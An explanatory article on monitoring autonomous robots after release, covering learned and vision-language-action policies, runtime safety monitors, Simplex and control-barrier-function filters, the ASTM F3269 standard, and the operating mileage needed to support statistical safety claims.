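# Monitoring Robot Decision-Making After Release

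## How robots make decisions and how they are monitored

Many robots now choose their own actions. A driverless car picks a speed and a path, a delivery drone picks a way around a tree, and a robot arm picks where to close its gripper. Manufacturers test these robots before release in simulation, in laboratories and on closed tracks, but the tests never fully reproduce the streets, warehouses and homes where the robots will operate. Monitoring after release means watching how the robots behave, stepping in when something goes wrong, and using the record to check whether they are as safe as the tests suggested.

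Much of the difficulty comes from learned policies, which are trained models, usually neural networks, that map what a robot senses to what it does next. Nobody writes a learned policy's rules by hand, so engineers can't look them up when it misbehaves. For conventional controllers, engineers can often state the required behaviour in a formal logic and prove that the controller meets it. This analysis is much harder for deep networks, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of attempts to extend such proofs to learned policies.

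### A robot built from separate parts

The older way to build an autonomous robot divides the work into stages. In a driverless car approaching a parked van with a pedestrian beside it, perception software combines the readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of what is around the car and where, including the van, the pedestrian and the edge of the lane. Prediction software uses the list to estimate where each road user will be over the next few seconds. It might give a one-in-ten chance that the pedestrian steps out. Planning software takes account of that chance and produces a trajectory (a path with a speed at every point), which here slows the car and shifts it slightly away from the van. Control software converts the trajectory into steering angles and brake pressure. The cycle then repeats with new sensor readings.

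A monitor can inspect what each stage passes to the next. It can check whether a pedestrian on the list disappeared from one moment to the next, whether the planned path crosses a spot where someone is likely to be, and whether the brakes did what the plan required. When something goes wrong, engineers can often trace the fault to one stage. This monitoring is weakest against errors near the start. If perception never detects the pedestrian, the later stages will plan correctly for an empty road, and checking the plan will not reveal the error.

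Few companies still build cars exactly this way. Waymo, which has the largest public record of driverless miles, has moved to fewer and larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that engineers train as a whole, but which still outputs explicit objects and road features along the way so that other software can check them. A separate onboard layer then tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends this layer by arguing that a single network running from pixels to steering is a black box. The argument is reasonable, but Waymo has a commercial stake in it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president uses it against competitors. Neither Waymo post reports how often the layer rejects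 a trajectory.

### A robot run by a vision-language-action model

Robot arms have gone further in the other direction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers start from a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, treat the policy as a probability distribution over movements, which in simplified notation is

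$$P(m_1, \dots, m_H \mid \text{images}, \text{instruction}, \text{joints})$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_H$ are the next $H$ movements, together called a "chunk". The robot chooses these movements using the terms after the bar, which are the camera images, the written instruction and usually the positions of its joints.

Suppose a robot is told to put a black bowl on a plate. Its model takes in camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and a fraction of a second later it outputs a short sequence of arm and gripper movements, called a chunk. The robot carries out some of the chunk, takes new pictures and computes another. It does this without passing a list of objects from one stage to the next or using a separate planner to draw a path. The widely used model π0 needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a high-end consumer graphics card and can drive an arm at up to 50 movements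 a second.

That leaves a monitor with only the inputs, the movements and the network's internal activations, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Watching the robot from outside is often not enough to explain a failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes just short of the bowl. An onlooker cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started the grasp too early. The paper's method splits the activations into features and matches some of them to plain facts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If the closing feature is active while the nearness feature is not, the monitor reports an early closure.

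The planned movements also give a monitor some information. Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that successive chunks overlap. If a policy predicts 16 movements and the robot carries out 8 before computing again, the last 8 of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments. A monitor can measure how much they disagree. A policy that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again is probably in trouble. A monitor can also keep a history, which is useful because most VLAs, according to Kadam and Parsa, work only from the current images. A robot may therefore repeat the same failed grasp for a minute without the policy detecting the repetition.

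Several models restore some of the visibility that the VLA removed by outputting a short text subtask or a sketched path before they move. A monitor can read either one, but a sensible subtask does not guarantee that the arm will carry it out. A newer approach hands control to a general-purpose language model. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on an entry to a contest in simulated homes, describes a system that sends 14 tasks to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agent could solve some tasks that the team's VLA could not.

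### Who watches, and how fast

Monitoring happens at three levels, with different observers, different speeds and different powers to act.

A safety monitor is a component that watches a running robot and raises an alarm or triggers a response when some condition is met. Onboard monitors do this within milliseconds to seconds. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which the monitor turns everything observed so far into one number and raises an alarm the first time that number passes a threshold. A fallback then takes over, which is a simpler action or controller, such as braking to a stop. The monitor may also slow the robot, make it retry, or call a person. Runtime assurance refers to designs in which a trusted monitor and fallback limit what an untrusted controller can do.

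How quickly a monitor must respond depends on the danger. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a proposed Amazon Robotics design for warehouse robots that carry stock at up to 2 metres per second. When a person comes within braking distance, the stop command must go out within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases. At top speed, the robot travels 20 centimetres in that time, before it begins to brake. If the inputs are unfamiliar or a sensor is fading, the design allows 2 seconds to slow to half a metre per second. Some useful monitors are much slower. Agia had the language model GPT-4o judge from video whether a robot was making progress on its task, and an answer took 14 seconds on average. That is fast enough for a robot that has stalled but too slow to prevent a collision. Whether stopping is a safe fallback also depends on the robot,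 since a wheeled cart can halt almost anywhere but a drone has to stay in the air or find somewhere to land.

The company that operates the robots monitors its whole fleet over hours to months, using collected logs to find patterns that no single robot could. For example, forty hard brakes at the same junction in a week probably indicate a fault, even if each one might look insignificant alone. Waymo uses software called the Critic to flag poor driving in the millions of miles its cars drive each week. Engineers then retrain the driving system on better alternatives, and the new version goes through simulation and a safety review before release. An operator can also limit the area or weather in which its robots work, or take them out of service. Negri's proposal calls for an investigation within 24 hours when a safety measure worsens by more than 5%. Measures like this, with a threshold that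 tests a specific safety claim, are called safety performance indicators.

The operator has the best data but also an interest in what the monitoring finds. Waymo says it uses the Critic to keep the driving software from "grading its own homework", but it also says it builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. A blind spot in that model could affect all three.

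Regulators and outside researchers monitor robots from outside the company, usually over months to years. Regulators work from crash reports, complaints and data that companies must provide by law. They can open an investigation, restrict or withdraw permission to operate, and press for a recall, the formal remedy for a safety defect, which for software may be an over-the-air update. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began asking whether a Waymo recall from the previous year had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Outside oversight can also lead to changes quickly. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways the same month, and within days the company issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans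 robotaxis from freeways*). Outside researchers can publish their findings but can't order changes, and their work is limited by the data they can get.

### Measuring a monitor

Three quantities, measured over rollouts, describe how well an onboard monitor works. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. The detection rate is the share of failures on which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of rollouts that would have succeeded on which it raises one. Lead time is how long before the failure the alarm comes. The table gives counts from one experiment on a physical robot, in which Agia tried two monitors, separately and together, on 10 failed and 10 successful attempts to push a chair. One monitor measured the disagreement between successive chunks, and the other used GPT-4o to judge the video.

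| Monitor | Failures with an alarm | Successes with an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Disagreement between chunks | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4o judging the video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0% |

The table does not include lead time, which is how long before a failure the alarm came. Agia reports a mean detection time of 9.6 seconds for the two monitors together, but this is measured from the start of the rollout, so it does not give the lead time. The samples are also tiny. At the 95% confidence level, ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%, and one false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

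Whether a 10% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often the robot fails. If it fails once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts contain 10 failures and 990 successes. A monitor with the rates in the table's top row would raise 10 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Staff would have to answer about eleven alarms to find each real problem, and people in that position tend to stop responding to alarms.

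Once a monitor has stopped a robot in service, nobody can find out whether the robot would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, got around this in simulation by saving the state of each attempt at many points and replaying it with and without an intervention. In one set of 66 failures, only 34 had any saved point from which carrying on or a scripted recovery move had a reasonable chance of success. For the other 32, an earlier warning would not have helped without a better fallback. They also calculated how many false alarms are tolerable when the only response is to stop, reset and start over. Even if a detector caught every failure immediately, needless resets would waste more time than it saved once its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0 to 3.3%. That limit applies to tabletop tasks where a failure only wastes time. Where a failure can kill someone,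 far more false alarms may be acceptable, up to the point where sudden stops become dangerous themselves.

### What evidence from before release takes for granted

Every test result holds only under certain conditions. A robot's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds for a car. For the warehouse robots in Negri's example, the ODD includes an indoor site with a fixed layout, light between 1,000 and 10,000 lux, and at most 40 robots per zone.

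A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a robot will not injure anyone in a particular warehouse. Narrower claims support the main one, such as that the robot detects people in time to stop, and test results support those narrower claims. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules for driverless vehicles, links the safety case to monitoring because manufacturers must investigate what happens in service and use the findings to revise their account of the hazards. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, and they also require vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

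The link matters because the argument's assumptions can stop being true while the document stays the same. For this reason, *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, recommends treating deployment as the start of continuous assurance.

The most obvious assumption concerns conditions, and learned policies can be very sensitive to them. Kadam and Parsa cite simulated tests in which the success rates of two well-known VLAs fell from above 90% to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. Policies can also be sensitive to wording. In *OGAM* (2026), four VLAs completed all ten tasks under the original instructions, but when the instructions were paraphrased, OpenVLA succeeded in only 63 of 130 attempts, while the newer π0.5 succeeded in 119. An ODD does not always cover such changes. In one of Negri's illustrative scenarios, the warehouse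 lighting drifts from a warmer to a cooler white over three months, while perception accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7%. The ODD limits brightness but not colour, so the robots would remain within it throughout.

Retraining a network to fix one behaviour can unintentionally change others, so miles driven on the old software version are evidence about the new one only as far as the two behave alike. The fix itself may also fail. Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses, and said the corrected version was fully deployed by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*, an entry in an online case register. The fix did not end the problem, but the count cannot show whether the incident rate rose or fell without the mileage before and after that date.

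People's appearance and behavior can also change. In another of Negri's scenarios, staff wear yellow vests that do not match the training data, and the robot fails to stop for a person even though every component is working as designed. Pedestrians who learn that a driverless car always gives way may start to step out in front of it, which tests with hired pedestrians on a track would not have shown.

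## What control theory guarantees about a safety monitor with a fallback

Control theory is the mathematics of steering physical systems. If a robot has a monitor and a fallback, engineers can use control theory to prove that the robot will never enter a forbidden condition, whatever its main controller does, even if that controller is a learned policy that nobody can analyse. Such a proof is stronger than a detection rate measured over a few dozen rollouts, because it covers every command the controller could issue, including those that never came up in testing. But the proof depends on assumptions about sensors, floors, brakes and people, and these may stop being true after release.

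A warehouse cart driving towards a shelf is enough to show how the proof works. The cart has a top speed of 2 metres per second (m/s), and its brakes can take 2 m/s off its speed every second, written 2 m/s². A monitor checks the cart ten times a second, so any command it lets through runs for 0.1 seconds before it can intervene again. A cart at speed $v$, with delay $t$ and braking $a$, needs a stopping distance of

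$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At top speed the cart covers 0.2 metres during the delay and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which began in the 1990s as a way to change factory software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that turned down a proven improvement because the last change to its control code had halted production. The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This does not help with upgrades. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect because the others outvote them, and upgrading the majority lets a bug in the new version bring down the plant.

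Simplex runs a new, untrusted controller that does the job well alongside an older fallback that engineers trust to do it safely. A switching rule gives control to the fallback when the new controller is about to cause trouble. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated the design on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2001) summarized the idea in the title of a later paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

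On the cart, the untrusted controller might be a neural network, and the fallback is full braking. Every tenth of a second, the monitor reads the distance to the shelf, the cart's speed, and the network's proposed command. It calculates where the cart would be a tenth of a second later if it followed the command, and checks whether full braking from that point would still stop it before it hits the shelf. If it would, the monitor sends the command to the motors; otherwise, it applies full braking.

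Suppose the cart is 1.3 metres from the shelf, moving at 2 m/s, and the network commands it to keep going. Continuing for the tenth of a second until the next check would leave 1.1 metres, and braking takes 1 metre, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, continuing would leave only 0.9 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the cart brakes, stopping 10 centimetres short of the shelf.

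The monitor allows a command from the network if the fallback could still cope afterwards, without judging whether the command was a good one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains why by comparing the problem to sorting a list. A fast, unverified sorting program is safe to use if a simple checker confirms that its output is in order and a slow, verified program stands by. A robot's steering command often can't be checked for correctness in this way, but the monitor can check whether the fallback could still cope after it. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler second one based on control laws from the 747, then in use for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

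A designer also has to decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the robot may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out the actuators and jolts its load. The designer can instead keep the fallback in control until some further condition is met, such as a complete stop or a person's approval.

### Why obeying a rule now does not make a robot safe

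If the same cart is half a metre from the shelf and still moving at 2 m/s, it has not yet broken the rule against collisions, but it is certain to crash. Even if the brakes came on instantly, it would reach the shelf at 1.4 m/s.

Control theory handles this with two sets of states, where a state is everything needed to predict the robot's motion. For the cart, a state is the distance $d$ to the shelf and the speed $v$ towards it. The constraint set contains every state that obeys the rule at this moment, which means every state with $d \ge 0$. The safe set contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the robot within the constraint set from then on. Leaving out the delay for now, these are the states with

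$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At half a metre and 2 m/s, the cart is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, which begins at 1 metre at that speed.

The safe set is useful because it is forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in the set stays in it. To prove this for the cart, let $h = d - v^2/(2a)$ be the spare distance, the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. While the cart brakes at $a$, the distance $d$ and the braking distance $v^2/(2a)$ both shrink at rate $v$, so $h$ stays constant. A cart that begins braking with $h \ge 0$ therefore stops with a gap of $h$ in front of it. The monitor only has to ensure that braking begins before $h$ falls below zero.

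A safe set depends on the fallback as well as on the robot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in their tutorial on these designs, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that the set's size, shape and even existence depend on the controller. For example, if the brakes weaken, the safe set shrinks even though the shelf has not moved.

The cart's state is two numbers, but the state of a robot arm with seven joints is at least fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint. An exact safe set is usually too hard to compute for such a system. Engineers can instead prove that a smaller set is safe, but the monitor will then sometimes intervene unnecessarily. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce these unnecessary interventions by extending the set while the robot is running. When their monitor blocks a command,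 the software tries to prove that the fallback could still have kept the robot safe if the command had been allowed. If the proof succeeds, the monitor allows the same move next time.

A monitor can also work without computing a set in advance. At each step, it simulates the fallback from the state that the proposed command would lead to, and checks that the simulated robot stays safe until it reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely. For a cart, that condition is standing still. An aeroplane can't stand still, so designers use a circle that it can fly repeatedly in clear air. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these simulations become less reliable the further ahead they run.

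Simulation also reduces the need to prove the fallback safe in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents a version of Simplex in which even the fallback may be a neural network, and proves that enough checking during operation can still guarantee safety. Hobbs and colleagues explain that designs of this type stay safe because the robot always holds one complete escape plan that has passed the check. If the fallback fails to produce a new plan, the robot follows the old one to its end.

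### A filter that changes a command as little as possible

Simplex either passes a command or rejects it. The cart drives at full speed until 1.2 metres or less remain, then brakes as hard as it can, which can shift anything stacked on top. A safety filter works more gradually by finding, at every moment, the safe command closest to the controller's command.

Most filters of this type use a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The cart's spare distance is one. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

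$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer picks. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, a cart with 2 metres to spare may lose that margin at no more than 2 metres per second. With half a metre to spare, the limit is half a metre per second, and with nothing to spare, $h$ may not fall at all. Therefore $h$ never drops below zero, and the safe set is forward invariant.

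This only works if the robot can always obey the limit. Suppose the robot's motion follows $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command, $f$ describes how the robot would move with no command, and $g$ describes what the command adds. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition in its current form. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state,

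$$\sup_{u \in U} \left[ \nabla h(x)^{\top} \big( f(x) + g(x)u \big) \right] \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The expression in brackets is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $U$ is the set of commands the motors and brakes can carry out. The condition requires that at least one available command respect the limit. In the general version, $\alpha$ can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. For the cart, full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set because it keeps $h$ constant.

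The filter then solves a small optimization problem many times a second:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the untrusted controller's command. If it satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes it only as much as needed to satisfy the constraint. Finding this smallest change is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

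For the cart, $u$ is acceleration, and the constraint reduces to a ceiling on it:

$$u \le -a + \frac{\alpha a h}{v}$$

The filter takes the lower of this ceiling and the network's command. At 2 m/s with $\alpha$ at 1, the ceiling reaches zero when the cart is 3 metres from the shelf, so the cart must begin to slow down there. A cart still doing 2 m/s at 2 metres would have to brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at 1 metre it would have to brake fully. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 lets the cart hold its speed until 1.4 metres, but it then has to slow much more sharply. These figures assume that the filter acts continuously. A real filter updates at intervals, so the designer has to add a margin for the distance the cart travels between updates.

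The function $h$ should account for the braking distance as well as the distance $d$. The rate of change of $d$ is $-v$, which does not contain the command, so a filter that used $d$ alone would have nothing to adjust until it was too late. Including the braking distance makes the rate of change of $h$ depend on the command.

The guarantee covers only safety. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that would reach its goal on its own may not reach it when a safety filter is added. The combination can create unintended resting points, and some are stable, so a robot nudged away from a stable one will drift back. For example, a cart sent to a point behind a shelf might stop in front of the shelf and stay there because the filter blocks the network's commands to move forward. The cart would still be safe in the mathematical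 sense, even if it blocked an aisle.

Filters of this kind are already used with code that nobody has reviewed. The Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots, lets outsiders run their own programs on the robots over the internet and relies on a barrier-function filter to prevent collisions between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as treating each submitted program as a black box.

### What ASTM F3269-21 asks for

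Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It sets out how to use runtime assurance on aircraft whose software is too complex to certify in the usual way. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones. The standard treats the complex software as unassured and requires the parts around it to be shown to be safe.

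There are four such parts. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency before anything else relies on it. A safety monitor watches for misbehaviour, a switch selects which output reaches the aircraft, and a recovery function, which may be a human pilot, acts as the fallback. Developers must derive requirements for these parts from the standard, write them into the larger system's specification, and then verify and validate them there.

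Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the standard, explain the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*. They were writing about a draft, so details of the published text may differ. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all reach the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If an autopilot failure could bring down the aircraft, that is the most demanding level. The approach reduces the work of verification because these parts are simple, and a braking rule is far easier to verify than a neural network.

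The draft's main test is whether developers have safeguards for every condition in which the complex function is meant to work. Developers list these conditions, such as the function's range of speeds. Under each one, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, developers must build it or rule out operation there. They must also allow for delays and set the monitor's trigger early enough for the recovery to succeed.

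This process would expose the cart's wet-floor problem before release. Full braking from 1.2 metres stops the cart in time on a dry floor, but not on a wet one. The developers must therefore plan every stop for weaker braking, add a monitor that recognises wet floors, or keep the carts off wet floors, which still requires someone or something to notice the water.

The standard does not specify how to calculate the boundary. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the working group left implementation out of scope. The quality of the guarantee therefore depends on the physics model the developers use.

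### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof assumes a correct estimate of the cart's state, a correct model of how it moves, a safe fallback, and a complete list of the hazards. Small errors in the first two have a surprisingly large effect. The table shows how fast the cart is moving when it reaches the shelf if one thing differs from the design. In each case, the cart is moving at 2 m/s when the monitor intervenes, at the last moment it calculates to be safe.

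| What differs from the design | True distance when the monitor steps in | Speed at the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 m | 0 |
| Speed sensor reads 10% too low | 0.99 m | 0.9 m/s |
| Distance sensor reads 0.3 m too far | 0.9 m | 1.1 m/s |
| Delay is 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s | 1.2 m | 1.3 m/s |
| Wet floor halves the braking | 1.2 m | 1.4 m/s |
| Wet floor, monitor set for it | 2.2 m | 0 |

#### The state estimate

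The monitor relies on sensor readings. A knocked bracket or a dirty lens can shift a distance reading by 30 centimetres, and the cart then hits the shelf at 1.1 m/s even though every component follows its specification. Glass that the laser scanner cannot detect, or an object that the perception software misses, is worse because the monitor then has no distance to check.

As a defence, Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings fall within a reasonable range. They draw on the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn that became a dive. A faulty navigation unit could make it pull towards the ground, so it must not act when a subsystem it relies on has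 failed. Such checks will catch a sensor that has stopped working or gives wildly wrong readings, but they are much less likely to catch one that is wrong by a plausible amount.

#### The model of motion

A wet floor that halves the cart's braking to 1 m/s² raises the stopping distance from 1.2 to 2.2 metres. If the monitor is still set for 1.2, the cart covers 0.2 metres before the brakes act and has 1 metre left. It arrives at

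$$\sqrt{2^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 1} \approx 1.4 \text{ m/s}$$

with half of its original energy. The proof is still valid mathematics, but it describes a cart on a dry floor.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) acknowledge this limit of Simplex in *RSimplex*, noting that a safety boundary calculated for an intact machine may be wrong for a damaged one. In their example, wheel damage increases the friction on a cart that balances a pole. They add a second monitor that compares the machine's actual motion with the model's prediction and hands control to a more robust fallback when the difference grows too large. The method requires known limits on how far the motion can depart from the model, and it assumes that no sensor or actuator fails. Worn brakes on the warehouse cart would probably violate that last assumption.

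Comparing a cart's motion with its predicted motion can also miss a slippery floor, because tyres slip only when braking requires more grip than the floor provides. A cart that normally slows at 0.5 m/s² would behave the same on the dry floor and the wet one until it had to make an emergency stop. To detect the problem sooner, operators could have each cart brake hard occasionally in an empty aisle and log the result.

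The alternative is to design for the worst case. In the robust version of a barrier function, the inequality must hold for every disturbance within a stated range. When that range has flat sides and corners, checking the corners is enough. For the cart, this means planning every stop for braking of 1 m/s² and allowing 2.2 metres. On a dry floor, the cart will then stop a metre earlier than necessary. The range is also a guess made before release. If spilled oil halved the braking again, to 0.5 m/s², the cart would once more hit the shelf at 1.4 m/s.

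A filter can still provide some protection against disturbances it was not designed for. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the robot stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. The robot may cross the original boundary, but only by a limited amount. A designer who can estimate that amount can move the boundary inwards to compensate.

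#### The fallback

Much of the research on Simplex assumes that the fallback has been verified. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise this assumption because the architecture's guarantees do not hold without that verification. Verification is difficult even for simple controllers, since the proof has to cover unlimited time.

A fallback can also work exactly as its designers proved and still cause harm, because it may be safe only against the hazard it was built for. Hard braking might tip a tall load onto someone walking beside the cart. A stopped cart might block a fire exit or stand in the path of a forklift. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a collision while a pedestrian was trapped beneath it.

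The developers of the F-16 system dealt with this by ranking "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. For instance, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could be as dangerous as the ground. Hobbs and colleagues credit this ordering with getting pilots to accept the system. For robots that move into new buildings after release, somebody has to compile an equivalent list of exceptions for each site.

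#### The list of hazards

A monitor enforces only the constraints that someone has written down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested how much this matters in a driving simulator. The car received faulty high-level commands that made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted zones or use up its travel budget. All of these faults could occur without a crash. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving dangers detected none of the faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor.

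Tsai and Hariri then added rules about checkpoints, zones and budgets, and had the monitor look several steps ahead. Mission success rose to 73%, and the share of runs that violated a restricted zone fell from 31% to 15%. Since the new rules matched the types of fault that the experiment injected, the improvement shows the value of rules for hazards that someone has anticipated. Even so, the monitor detected only 59% of the faults.

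For a cart or a car, the worst hazards are mostly collisions, which are easy to express as distances and speeds. The hazards of household robots are harder to express. A filter can keep an arm driven by a vision-language-action model from striking a person or the table, but no simple formula in joint angles describes leaving a knife where a child can reach it or pouring water over a laptop. A guarantee against collisions therefore covers a smaller share of the danger in a kitchen than in a warehouse aisle.

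### Changing the controller without redoing the proof

Runtime assurance is an attractive way to handle the unintended changes that retraining can bring. If the proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, engineers can replace the controller and keep the proof. Simplex was invented to allow such replacements, and ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification among the benefits of its standard.

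In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA check the argument with a computer proof tool. They reduce the safety of a Simplex system to three claims. First, the system starts in a safe state, with either the monitor's condition or a handover condition satisfied. Second, while the untrusted controller is in charge, the system stays safe, and the handover condition holds whenever the monitor's condition fails. Third, from any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

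Only the claim about the untrusted controller mentions it at all, and it requires very little. One of the team's examples has two drones flying straight at each other, with a fallback that moves one of them sideways. If neither flies faster than $V$, the drone can sidestep with acceleration $A$, the monitor checks at least every $\tau$ seconds and the drones must stay a distance $D$ apart, the untrusted controller may stay in charge while the gap exceeds

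$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

The square root is the time the sidestep takes, and $2V$ is the fastest the drones can approach each other. The delay between checks adds distance just as it does for the cart. The proof also requires $\tau$ to be shorter than the sidestep. The formula doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so any controller that keeps to the speed limit can replace it.

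An update can make the cart exceed that speed limit. Suppose a new policy drives the warehouse cart at 3 m/s instead of 2, which raises its stopping distance to 2.55 metres. A monitor that calculates the distance from the current speed will adjust, but if the cart's sensor reaches only 2.4 metres, the cart will detect the shelf too late to stop, even though the monitor and brakes haven't changed. An update can also change something the monitor shares with the controller, such as the network that detects obstacles, and then the old evidence about the state estimate no longer applies.

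The proof also puts no limit on how often the fallback acts. Suppose the floor is wet 1% of the time, emergency stops are no more likely on a wet floor than on a dry one, and a cart hits the shelf whenever it makes an emergency stop on a wet patch. If the old policy triggers 10 emergency stops a month across the fleet, the operator can expect a collision about once every ten months. If a new policy drives more boldly and triggers 200, the operator can expect about two collisions a month. Both policies have the same proof, and both are safe on a dry floor.

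Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. They suggest comparing designs by how long the fallback is in control and how much it changes the commands. An operator could also log these quantities before and after each update. A jump in the number of interventions would show that the fleet's safety had begun to depend more on the assumptions behind the guarantee, possibly well before a robot hit a shelf.

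## How much operating experience a safety claim needs

A proof can establish that a cart will stop in time on a dry floor, but an operator can learn how often the floor is wet, the sensors misread or a learned policy behaves badly only by counting. The operator counts events, such as injuries, against exposure, the amount of operation in miles, hours or tasks. Serious events are rare, so a safety claim can require far more exposure than a company can collect before release.

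### A record with no failures

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death, and its operator wants to claim that the true death rate is below a limit of $r$ per mile. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of exactly $r$, the chance of such a clean record is $e^{-rn}$, which shrinks as the miles add up. The operator can reject $r$, and every higher rate, once that chance falls to a chosen level $\alpha$:

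$$e^{-rn} = \alpha \quad \Rightarrow \quad n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{r}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3, so the fleet needs about $3/r$ miles. The formula works for any robot and any unit of exposure. For a robot arm, 300 rollouts without a failure support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. A warehouse fleet needs 3 million hours without an injury to support the claim that its injury rate is below one per million hours.

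NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 death rate on US roads at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. A fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that it does better than the 2025 rate. This requirement grows as human drivers become safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles.

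If the fleet has one death, it needs $4.74/r$ miles in total, or 431 million at the 2025 rate. With two deaths, it needs 572 million.

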